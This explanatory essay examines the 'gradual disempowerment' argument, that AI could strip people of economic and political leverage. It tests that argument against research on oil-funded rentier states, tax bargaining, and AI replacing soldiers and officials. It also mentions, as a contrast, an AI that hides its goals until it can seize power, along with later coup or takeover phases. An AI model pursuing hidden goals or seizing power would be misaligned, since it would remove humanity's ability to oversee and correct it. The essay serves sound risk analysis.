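# Gradual Disempowerment and the Rentier-State Argument about AI

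## The argument that AI will make governments and markets need people less

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way in which humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI). AI would replace humans in many small steps, without a sudden takeover, and people would lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) coined the term. Its six authors are Jan Kulveit, who belongs to a research group at Charles University in Prague; Raymond Douglas; Nora Ammann; Deger Turan; David Krueger, a professor in Montreal; and David Duvenaud, a professor in Toronto. A conference version came out later the same year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

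Kulveit and colleagues argue that catastrophe could come gradually, even if each AI system were aligned, meaning that it pursued what its designers or users intend. Alignment is the usual answer to a more familiar and abrupt scenario, in which an AI system hides its own goals until it is strong enough to seize power. In the gradual scenario, nobody has to plot anything. A bank replaces its loan officers, a ministry replaces its caseworkers, a lonely man finds a chatbot easier company than his neighbours, and each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. Duvenaud discussed the argument with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, in an interview recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026. He said that AI systems could faithfully serve the people or groups who run them, and civilisation as a whole could still head towards outcomes that no one wants.

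### Why people have influence now

Much of the argument depends on the concept of leverage, the power a group has because someone needs what it can withhold. Bus drivers who threaten to strike have leverage over a city as long as nobody else can drive the buses. Other groups can withhold taxes, military service or consent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions roughly aligned with their interests. Explicit control is influence that people exert on purpose, as when they vote out a mayor who let the schools decay. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work and thought. A government that wants a strong economy needs workers who can read and are healthy enough to work, so it has a reason to pay for schools and clinics even when voters aren't thinking about either. Kulveit and colleagues remark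 that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Their case runs to six core claims, which condense to four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and they do so partly because they need people.
2. AI can replace people in the roles they now fill, and competition pushes firms and states to let it.
3. Once the need is gone, explicit controls such as votes and purchases weaken too.
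4. The economy, the state and culture will not reliably correct one another, and each can make the others worse.

If all four hold, people could lose their influence for good.

The word "partly" matters in the first premise because need alone has never guaranteed decent treatment. Slaveholders needed their slaves, and the North Korean state needs its farmers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud makes a narrower claim, that Western states have treated their people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective recipe for growth. On that account, people were protected because states needed willing, educated work, which is hard to get by force. Cruder kinds of need only limit how badly people are treated. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This is a large claim about history, and he doesn't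 address rival explanations of why rights spread.

The second premise requires more than capable machines, because people might decline to use them. The argument therefore depends on competition, in which a firm or government that refuses to use AI loses ground to one that does. Duvenaud gives the example of surgery. Once machines operate better than people do, he says, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look as reckless as a parent who lets a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Distrust of AI would not necessarily slow adoption either. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post from early 2026, Krueger compares AI to the film policeman who is a loose cannon but gets results, so his bosses keep giving him cases.

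Duvenaud also likens future human workers to 12-year-olds, whom few employers would want at a dollar an hour and whom the law forbids them to hire. But the comparison suggests that laws can withstand competition, since rich countries ban children from most work and competition between those countries has not ended the ban. Perhaps that is because schooling pays better in the long run, in which case the ban never put them at a competitive disadvantage. Still, refusing to replace people with AI will disadvantage some institutions more than others, and a hedge fund that refuses will probably lose out much faster than a parish council.

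### The market case, step by step

A market economy serves ordinary people through a loop in which firms pay wages, people spend them, and firms produce what people buy. Someone who wants a coffee and has three dollars gives growers, shippers and roasters a reason to supply it, and none of them has to care about that person. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), which gives a rough idea of how much production depends on household spending. They put the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, at about 60%, which roughly indicates how much income people get by being useful to an employer.

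If AI does the work, the first effect is that money once paid in wages goes to whoever owns the AI systems, the chips and the power stations. Households then have a smaller share of the money in the economy, so firms have less reason to produce for them and more reason to sell to governments, to the owners of AI and to one another. Ordinary people become a small market without anyone deciding to ignore them.

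This can happen without anyone getting poorer. Suppose, hypothetically, that an economy grows tenfold while household spending doubles. Households that used to buy 70% of output now buy 14%, so their choices influence a much smaller share of production even though they spend twice as much.

Economists have a standard objection to the first step, which Duvenaud raises himself. They consider it a fallacy that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. By the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading for the rest, so there should always be some wage at which it pays to hire a person. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that hiring people costs a business more than their wages, because they are slow, make mistakes and hold up work built around machines. His interviewer,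 Rob Wiblin, adds that machines may eventually do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person, and Duvenaud agrees.

The reply seems right. Comparative advantage guarantees a wage, but not necessarily one that people can live on. If an AI system does an hour of bookkeeping for five cents, no employer will pay a bookkeeper much more than five cents for that hour. But the reply can't establish when wages would fall that low. While computing power is scarce and has better uses than bookkeeping, machine time stays expensive, and human wages can stay up with it.

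The loop has a bigger gap further along, because wages are not the only thing that funds consumption. People who own shares in AI companies would collect dividends, and a government could tax AI profits and send everyone a cheque. Spending could hold up even with a labour share near zero. But people would lose the leverage that employees get from being able to quit, since someone living on a government cheque has nothing to withhold from the government. Shareholders would be better placed, though a share is a legal claim and is worth only what courts and officials will enforce. So the market case ultimately depends on who controls the state.

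Kulveit and colleagues also raise a worry that does not depend on unemployment. Markets already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better at earning those rewards. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving each producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

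### The state, culture and the links between them

The same argument applies to states, which need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues write that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Duvenaud describes what might happen if a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) were most people's only income. They could get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger payment to their own group, so they would become something like full-time activists, and the government would keep shifting towards whichever group was winning at the time. Officials would then have a strong reason to insulate themselves from the public, and Duvenaud expects states that still give people a meaningful part in government to be at a disadvantage against those that don't.

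Every adult could still vote under the same laws. But according to the third premise, governments could ignore the result more easily, because voters could no longer back it with a strike or a tax revolt, and an automated army has no conscripts who might refuse to fire. This looks like the least secure of the four premises. Voters would still have their full powers while jobs were disappearing, and could use them to entrench their position before they lost that leverage. Whether they would succeed depends a good deal on the fourth premise.

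The cultural argument, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Kulveit, is that customs, beliefs and stories spread by copying, which until now has required people. In the past, a group with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to die out or fall to its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. He thinks this check has already weakened, because societies are richer and share something closer to one global culture. With AI, machines can produce culture and pass it to each other, so a norm could flourish without suiting any human being. People who spend much of their day talking to AI will also absorb ideas through those conversations. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to art and companionship, where AI would compete directly for human attention and affection. The cultural argument is harder to test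 than the market one because it has no measure like the labour share to track. Wiblin calls it the most original part of the paper and perhaps the hardest to understand.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may not be able to protect their economic power by voting for laws, because economic power also shapes politics. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying and on persuading the public. The friendlier policy that results lets them replace more people, which brings in more profit to spend. AI may also give states new ways to shape what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to organise against these changes.

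People would presumably notice, and they would have AI advisers to help them. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. First, people who foresee a disaster don't always manage to coordinate to prevent it. Everyone can see a world war coming, for example, and their efforts to prevent it can help cause it. Second, a government may not let its citizens have AI that is fully on their side, since such an AI could organise a very effective protest or a coup. He says it is "not at all clear" which force would win.

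### Losing influence and losing everything

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than anyone alive now, but lose their share of influence over where society goes, as the households in the tenfold economy do. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

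Extinction is a risk because keeping people alive and well takes a great deal of land, energy and food, all of which have other uses. People who cannot pay for those things, compel anyone to provide them or offer anything in exchange depend on the goodwill of institutions that have no use for them. Duvenaud imagines a moral case against supporting them: the resources that support one "legacy human" might run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving, so spending them on the human would come to look irresponsible. In Krueger's account, extinction could happen without anyone wanting people dead, if companies and governments use AI to pursue goals such as quarterly profits or national security until they destroy things that humans need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that because the loss of human power would be worldwide and permanent, it "could plausibly lead to human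 extinction".

That hedge is appropriate. Relative disempowerment does not by itself lead to absolute disempowerment, since a small share of an enormous economy would feed everybody many times over. It could do so if the price of essentials such as land and energy rose faster than human incomes, or if whoever controls the state stopped honouring people's claims to property and support.

Neither Duvenaud nor Krueger has since softened the thesis, though both now contrast it less sharply with sudden takeover. In the interview published in January 2026, Duvenaud said the most likely course was gradual loss, perhaps until much of the military was automated, followed by a fast phase such as a coup. He also put the chance of humanity losing much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. Krueger wrote in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that the gradual process is entirely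 compatible with a rogue AI, and that competition may well drive both at once. He conceded that the paper had introduced both a concept and an argument, and that the two remain "somewhat jumbled" in his own mind as well as in public debate. They are worth separating, because someone can find the concept useful for describing what AI does to a profession or a ministry and still reject the third premise. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, took the strong view of the stakes that the title suggests. By October the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

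### How much rests on rentier states

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, classically oil money paid from abroad, and little from taxing its citizens. Rent here means income from owning or controlling a scarce asset, beyond what it takes to keep that asset in use. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states only in short passages in three subsections of their chapter on the state, so their whole theory is not an extrapolation from the Gulf monarchies. They use the comparison to illustrate how a government behaves when it does not depend on its people for money. Their argument about markets does not rely on the comparison, since it needs only the loop between wages, spending and production, and their argument about culture does not rely on it either.

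If political scientists turned out to be wrong about oil and democracy, the third premise would be weaker, but the first two and most of the fourth would not be affected. The third premise is a prediction about what governments do once they can pay their bills without relying on their citizens, and oil states are the closest thing to a record of governments in that position.

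## What oil states show about rulers who do not need taxes

The idea that rulers listen to the people whose money they need comes from European history long before oil. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that early modern wars grew too expensive for kings to fund from their own lands or by selling offices, so they had to ask their subjects for taxes and soldiers. Subjects who could hide their wealth or refuse to serve could ask for something in return. As Weigel (2020) summarizes this account in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, people resisted paying until rulers made concessions, and the bargaining led to wider political participation and more accountable government. Not every historian accepts that taxation developed through such bargaining, since kings also collected taxes by force.

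A ruler with oil revenue does not have to bargain with citizens for taxes. Hossein Mahdavy, an Iranian economist, made this point in a 1970 essay on Iran under the Shah. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the essay was mostly about industrial development and discussed politics only briefly at the end. There Mahdavy observed that a government living on payments from foreigners can expand without taxing its citizens, which makes it independent of them and leaves it with money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars condensed the idea into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

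### What counts as a rentier state

Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became his country's prime minister, supplied the definition that most specialists adopted. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions:

1. Rents predominate in the economy. Every economy has some, so this is a matter of judgment.
2. The rents come from abroad.
3. Only a few people take part in producing them, and everyone else is busy distributing or spending them.
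4. The government is the main recipient.

The condition about foreign money excludes rent that landlords collect from tenants within the country, because that rent depends on the tenants' productive work on the land. Foreign oil buyers can support a country where hardly anybody is productive. The condition about small numbers rules out a country that lives off beach tourism, because tourism employs much of the population.

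The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted the description of a rentier state well. Beblawi reported that oil brought in more than 90% of their government revenue and 60 to 80% of GDP, but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the labour force. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, called such countries allocation states, as opposed to production states, which have to raise revenue from their own economies.

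In an allocation state, citizenship becomes a financial asset. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait began passing oil money to prominent families by buying their land at prices that had little to do with its market value. Later, during a stock market boom, the government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, and people who didn't want theirs sold the right to them, using their citizenship certificates as proof. Beblawi concluded that people who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding" about political participation, a claim he illustrated at length but did not test.

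### Three ways oil might keep autocrats in power

The argument was almost impossible to test within the Middle East, because nearly every government there was authoritarian, with or without oil. The political scientist Michael Ross therefore used data on 113 states around the world from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He scored each state from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), then estimated how its score depended on its oil exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich Western economies), and the state's own previous score.

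Ross found that oil was bad for democracy. A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of oil alone. But oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the net effect is smaller. Ross gave the example of a hypothetical country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its score falls by 0.93 after five years if its average income was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Metals and other minerals had similar effects, but farm exports did not. That fits Beblawi's conditions, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private growers and traders.

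Ross also tested three explanations for how oil does this:

- **The rentier effect.** The government keeps taxes low, spends freely on patronage and uses its money to stop independent groups from forming, so people make fewer demands.
- **The repression effect.** People want democracy as much as anyone else does, but oil pays for the soldiers and police who hold them back.
- **The modernisation effect.** Growth elsewhere moves people into schools, cities and skilled jobs, where they learn to organise and gain bargaining power. Growth from oil may not.

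He added a measure of each mechanism to the model and checked whether the effect of oil shrank. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, its effect should shrink once the model accounts for taxes, and it shrank by 17%. Adding government spending to the model reduced the effect by 7% and adding military spending reduced it by 6%, though the link between military spending and autocracy was only marginally significant. Countries with a larger share of their workers in industry were more democratic, but he found little evidence that oil kept people out of those jobs. Schooling and urbanisation made no detectable difference.

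Ross fairly called these results suggestive. When he accounted for taxes, spending or the military, more than four-fifths of the oil effect remained each time, so either most of it had some other explanation or his measures were too crude to capture it. The effect of taxes on democracy was also no longer statistically significant when he looked at taxes two or three years earlier instead of one. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all, which fits poorly with a theory in which low taxes keep a population quiet for decades.

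### Whether oil is the cause

Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote to his article. When he used fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country only with itself at other times, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant, and neither were most of the other effects.

Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia had a ruling family and no parliament before it exported oil, so anyone comparing it with Denmark can easily blame oil for features that predate it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo tried to avoid this mistake by assembling data back to 1800 and following countries over time. They found no association between rising reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many versions of their analysis suggested that resources helped democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant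 states had benefited or been unaffected, and that at most eight might have suffered.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and partly agreed. They also found no strong evidence of a curse from 1800 to the 1970s, but they thought this was because governments received hardly any oil money for most of that time. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rents from poorer countries' oil. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets in a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976.

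Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if the threshold for a significant producer is $500 per person instead of $100. This time the result held with fixed effects included. Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 53 states because it had no comparison group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further over the same years.

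This reply is better evidence for the rentier-state argument than Ross's original result, because it connects the effect to money that reaches the government, as the theory does. Oil had little effect while foreign companies kept the profits. But the timing alone can't show that nationalisation was the cause, because oil prices also soared in the 1970s and a worldwide wave of democratisation began in the middle of that decade.

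If oil does matter, it might stop an autocracy from becoming democratic, or it might turn a democracy into an autocracy. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, examined these two effects separately, using data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. The more an autocracy depended on resources, the less likely it was to become a democracy, and the effect accumulated over time. They found no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived.

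Other research supports the finding about autocracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which concluded that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy, and reports that most studies attribute this to oil helping autocracies last longer. The evidence on democracies is much less settled. Some researchers found that oil stabilises them, others found no effect, and a few found that it can help bring them down in poorer countries. There are few oil-rich democracies outside the rich world, so researchers have little evidence to work with.

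Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that the curse, if it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American producers became democratic, African producers made some progress and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers split between democracies and durable dictatorships. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. After correcting for this bias, they find no evidence of a curse, and they suggest that oil may recently have helped new democracies become established in some regions.

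This conflicts less than it seems to with Ross's observation that no country with high oil and gas income had become democratic since 1960. Mexico and Indonesia are major producers that democratised, but their populations are large, so their oil income per person is modest. The Gulf monarchies have much more oil income per person and come closest to meeting Beblawi's conditions, so a defender of the theory could argue that this is where the effect should appear. But those monarchies also share small populations, tribal societies and borders that colonial powers did much to shape. With so few cases, it is very hard to tell whether oil or one of these other features kept their rulers in place.

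Together, these studies make it likely that since the 1970s oil revenue has helped some autocracies last. The evidence that it destroys democracies is much weaker.

### Whether being taxed makes people demand more

The country comparisons also don't settle whether taxing people leads them to demand a say in government, which is the central step in the theory. People might just hide their money instead. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how the money was spent. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy. In a post for the World Bank, Weigel described the results of laboratory experiments on the question as mixed.

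Weigel got better evidence from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and randomised the order in which it reached 356 neighbourhoods. In some neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered the owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the others, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry on their own initiative, and almost none did.

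The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. To see whether it also affected political participation, Weigel recorded who attended town hall meetings with officials and who left an anonymous evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to do at least one of these, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading over the roughly eight months between the collectors' visits and the measurements.

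People on the register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who hadn't. Many of the people who turned up were bargaining, offering to pay in future in exchange for better services. One complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?"

This is good evidence for the first half of Tilly's bargain, that people who are asked for money make demands. It doesn't show that the government gave them anything in return. It also doesn't show that people stop making demands when a government stops taxing them, which is the half that matters for oil states. People who have had a voice for generations may not give it up when their tax bills stop. The International Centre for Tax and Development points out that the campaign was the first time many residents had been asked for the tax,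 and that the effect may wear off as they get used to it. Ross's finding that tax effects are short-lived gives some reason to expect that.

### Losing a voice and losing welfare

The Gulf states fit the prediction that rulers who don't need taxes will give citizens little say in government, but contradict the prediction that such rulers will let citizens live in misery. People often confuse the two predictions. Even in the 1980s, Beblawi described the Gulf states' schools, health care and roads as usually adequate and sometimes excellent, and free or very cheap. Almost any citizen who wanted a government job could get one. Many foreigners, however, could practise a trade only under the name of a citizen who took a share of the proceeds.

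Theorists disagree about whether this generosity is normal. Rentier-state writers expect rulers to buy off the population. Economists who build formal models tend to expect neglect, because a ruler with oil gains little from a healthy, educated workforce and may fear one. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, show that both happen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource rents per person from 1995 to 2014. Each country had also had a single autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle controlled the money.

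Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. They argue that rulers who feel safe will keep the money for a small circle, but those facing an organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government will spend on welfare to win over its supporters. A separatist movement doesn't have this effect, because welfare won't satisfy people who want their own state, and rulers tend to treat separatism as a military problem. Governments without oil may also want to buy off their opponents, but they usually can't afford both that and more security.

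They developed the argument from Oman's experience in the 1960s and 1970s and then tested it on countries around the world. In oil states that faced such a movement, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil states that did not. Health care and education also became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. They found no comparable benefit from separatist movements, or in countries without oil.

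These rulers could do without taxes and most people's work, but they still needed a certain amount of acquiescence from their people. A movement that threatened to withdraw it had enough leverage to obtain welfare. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers in this position to prefer handouts to elections or parliaments, since oil lets them pay for the handouts and keep control. The benefits tend to outlast the threat, because taking them away would give the opposition something to rally around. The comfortable life of a Gulf citizen is therefore weak evidence that rulers look after people they have no reason to fear, though it does show that people can lose their political voice, or never gain one, without becoming poor.

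Statistics on oil and welfare often make oil states look worse than they are. Most studies find that resource-rich countries do badly on health and education for their level of income. But oil itself raises that income, sometimes enormously, so these studies are comparing a country like Oman with countries that became equally rich by other means. It would be fairer to compare Oman with an Oman without oil, which would probably be much poorer. Eibl and Hertog note that the few studies that try to correct for this problem find that resources improve human development.

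### Whether strong democracies are immune

Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. In 1995 its fuel exports came to more than 13% of GDP, only a little below Syria's share. Wiens and colleagues argue that Norway stayed democratic because, like Canada, Britain and the United States, it already had elections and institutions that could restrain its leaders by the time large oil revenues arrived. Citizens could therefore watch how the government used the money and punish it for abuses.

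Norway never became a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. Most of its economy is outside oil, and Norwegians have kept paying high taxes. Its history shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not how a democracy would fare if the government no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

Some evidence suggests that windfalls affect democracies in smaller ways. Ross's review describes research within the United States, Brazil and Argentina, where oil money or similar transfers tended to keep elected officials in office longer, though voters could still remove them. In Brazil, extra federal money also led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor.

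Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman studied what happened in Israel after companies discovered large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010, and Paz-Sawicki described the work in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026). The finance minister withstood heavy lobbying, and in 2011 Israel doubled the public's share of the profits. But when the competition commissioner tried to break up the gas monopoly in 2015, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90% of the gas.

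The researchers used 22 interviews and public records to identify 32 former officials who had gone to work for the gas industry, including three competition commissioners. Gas owners also had stakes in or business ties with the two leading television channels, and the industry used advertising to reward friendly coverage. Several regulators who had opposed the 2015 plan lost their posts. In 2023 the V-Dem Institute, which rates democracies, stopped classifying Israel as a liberal democracy.

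Paz-Sawicki suggests only that gas may have made the decline worse. Israel's democracy was also under strain from the occupation of the Palestinians, rising ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions, and a study of one country with so many other causes could hardly show more. The case is also weak evidence about rulers who can do without taxes, because gas never freed Israel's government from depending on taxpayers. The gas companies gained influence by hiring officials, courting the media and lobbying politicians, which is closer to the loop between profits and policy that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to Beblawi's account of the Gulf.

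## Whether AI income would work like oil income

In 2025 the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published the best-known version of the comparison between AI and oil. They coined the term "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the disputed claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly, have worse governments or stay less democratic. They argue that powerful organisations spend money on ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever holds power by voting or revolting. The first reason is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, and it applies to companies as well as governments. For example, a software company gives its engineers free meals because they could leave for a competitor.

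AI that could do nearly all human work would remove a government's financial return on educating its citizens. Building such AI takes enormous capital, so a few companies and states would probably control it, and its earnings would not depend on how educated the population was. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that a government that gained nothing from educated citizens would still have no financial reason to pay for schools.

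In "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to cause a stronger resource curse than oil does. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, and people who might work in them, because oil runs out. AI keeps improving, so a state that lives on AI income would have less reason to do this. They see two ways to escape: institutions strong enough to share the proceeds, as in Norway, or an economy in which people stay productive. Oman got its welfare state after a revolt put pressure on its ruler, but they don't trust that route with AI, because surveillance and cheap drones might let a ruler detect and defeat any revolt.

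AI that replaces workers would remove only one of Drago and Laine's two reasons for a government to look after its people, and a government that has to win elections would still have the other. For the curse to take hold in a democracy, AI would also have to weaken what voters and protesters can do. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine's warning sign is that budgets start to look more like those of resource states. But their list of such states includes Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and looks after its people very well.

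The legal scholar Stephen Holmes, in *The AI curse* (2026), makes a version of the argument that doesn't require AI to be as capable. He thinks AI could damage democracy without making anyone useless, if it made the people who own and govern things less dependent on everyone else. He credits workers, women, soldiers and dissidents with winning rights, but thinks mutual need helped those rights last. For example, rich city dwellers paid for sewers because they could catch diseases from the poor.

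Holmes concedes that data centres differ from oil wells. They need land, water, electricity and local permission, which residents can refuse. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area. But he warns that a determined government could force landowners to sell, overrule local planning or use emergency powers over the electricity grid. He doesn't mention that a company turned away by one county can build its data centre in the next county or in another country, whereas oil companies have to drill where the oil is. Residents therefore have much leverage only if many places refuse at once, which the poll suggests might happen.

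### How well AI fits the definition of a rentier state

Beblawi gives four conditions for a rentier state, and AI most clearly meets the one that only a few people produce the income. Data centres provide few permanent jobs, and AI that replaced most workers would not need many people to produce its income.

The condition that rents predominate is much further from being met, since about half of all income in the United States still goes to employees. Not all income from AI would be rent, either. If several companies sell similar AI, competition should push the price down towards what it costs to run, and customers will get most of the benefit. The rents would then go to whoever owns the things that stay scarce, perhaps chip factories or sites with cheap power.

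Beblawi also required the money to come from abroad. American and Chinese AI companies have huge markets at home, so much of their income would not meet this condition. He included this condition because domestic rent depends on the productive work of the people who pay it. That reason applies to AI today, since a law firm that buys an AI system pays for it with money its lawyers helped to earn. But in a fully automated economy, the buyers could be other automated firms. The money would still be domestic, but it would no longer depend on anyone's work, and a government that taxed it could be as independent of its people as one that sold oil to foreigners.

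AI fits worst with the condition that the government is the main recipient of the income. AI income goes first to private companies. Most oil income did too before the nationalisations of the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did little political harm in that period. A government can tax AI companies, but it would then depend on them for revenue. Chris Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a high tax might drive away capital, which moves easily between countries, and that a government dependent on big technology companies may listen mostly to them. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), the computing that AI requires has concentrated capital and increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to suit an industry.

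If rulers listen to whoever pays them, as the rentier-state argument assumes, the owners of AI would get the representation that taxpayers used to have. The result would look more like an oligarchy, in which the government had to bargain with a handful of firms, than like Kuwait, where the ruler handed out the money. A state could avoid this by seizing the companies, as oil states did. It would then fit Beblawi's model much more closely, provided the companies kept working after their founders and engineers lost control of them.

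A small, energy-rich country that hosted data centres for foreign customers, and whose government owned the land and power stations, would come closer to the classic rentier state. The United Arab Emirates is the obvious candidate. But Seva Gunitsky notes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that OpenAI and Oracle will run the giant data centre it is building with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, so American law will apply to the operators. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. A ruler who relied on such a data centre would depend less on his own citizens but much more on the US government.

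Unlike oil states, most countries would buy AI from abroad, so they would pay rents instead of collecting them. If AI also displaced their workers, their governments would lose tax revenue and have no windfall to replace it. They could not buy off the public as the Gulf monarchies did, and might have to cut services when people most needed them.

### What a tax strike would cost

Citizens have less leverage over a government that depends less on their taxes. Suppose a government has a budget of 100 and gets 80 of it from citizens' taxes. If half the citizens refuse to pay, it loses 40 and will struggle to pay its own staff. If taxes on AI companies then grow until citizens supply only 10 of the 100, the same refusal costs the government 5, which it could borrow or save elsewhere.

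As citizens lose leverage over the government, the owners of AI companies gain it. Suppose that citizens supply 10 of every 100 in government revenue and three AI companies supply 75, in equal parts. Any one of the companies could cost the government 25 by moving abroad, while half the population could cost it only 5 by refusing to pay.

Real tax strikes are rare, partly because employers usually deduct income tax before workers see the money. Taxpayers more often get leverage by working less, hiding income or emigrating. The sum also leaves out courts, strikes, unrest and votes, which count the same however little tax the voter pays. A strike can cost far more than the strikers pay in tax. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers won protections against fully automated equipment, and how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts.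 Both groups used their leverage while they still had it to protect their jobs, as the objection to the third premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* would suggest.

Strikes will become less effective as machines become able to do the strikers' work. Votes and court rulings depend on officials to carry them out, not on anyone's work in the economy, and protesters often depend on police officers refusing to shoot.

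### Replacing soldiers, police and officials

AI could go further than oil because it could replace soldiers. Oil money can buy a large army, but its soldiers are still people who may have relatives among the protesters. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Stefan Torges (2026) describes how armies rely on officers and soldiers to use their own judgement in narrow circumstances, such as when an order is illegal. If autonomous systems replaced them, one hacker or one insider at the top might be able to take control of a decisive share of the force. Torges thinks commanders will welcome protection against forged orders because it keeps them in control. They have much less reason to accept a system that can refuse their own orders, and it usually can't be installed without their agreement.

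Civil servants can also obstruct a ruler by leaking documents or working slowly. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this is possible because politicians never see everything civil servants do, and that AI is letting politicians see more by combining records once kept in separate systems. China tried something similar with its Zero Trust system. Gunitsky reports that it compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

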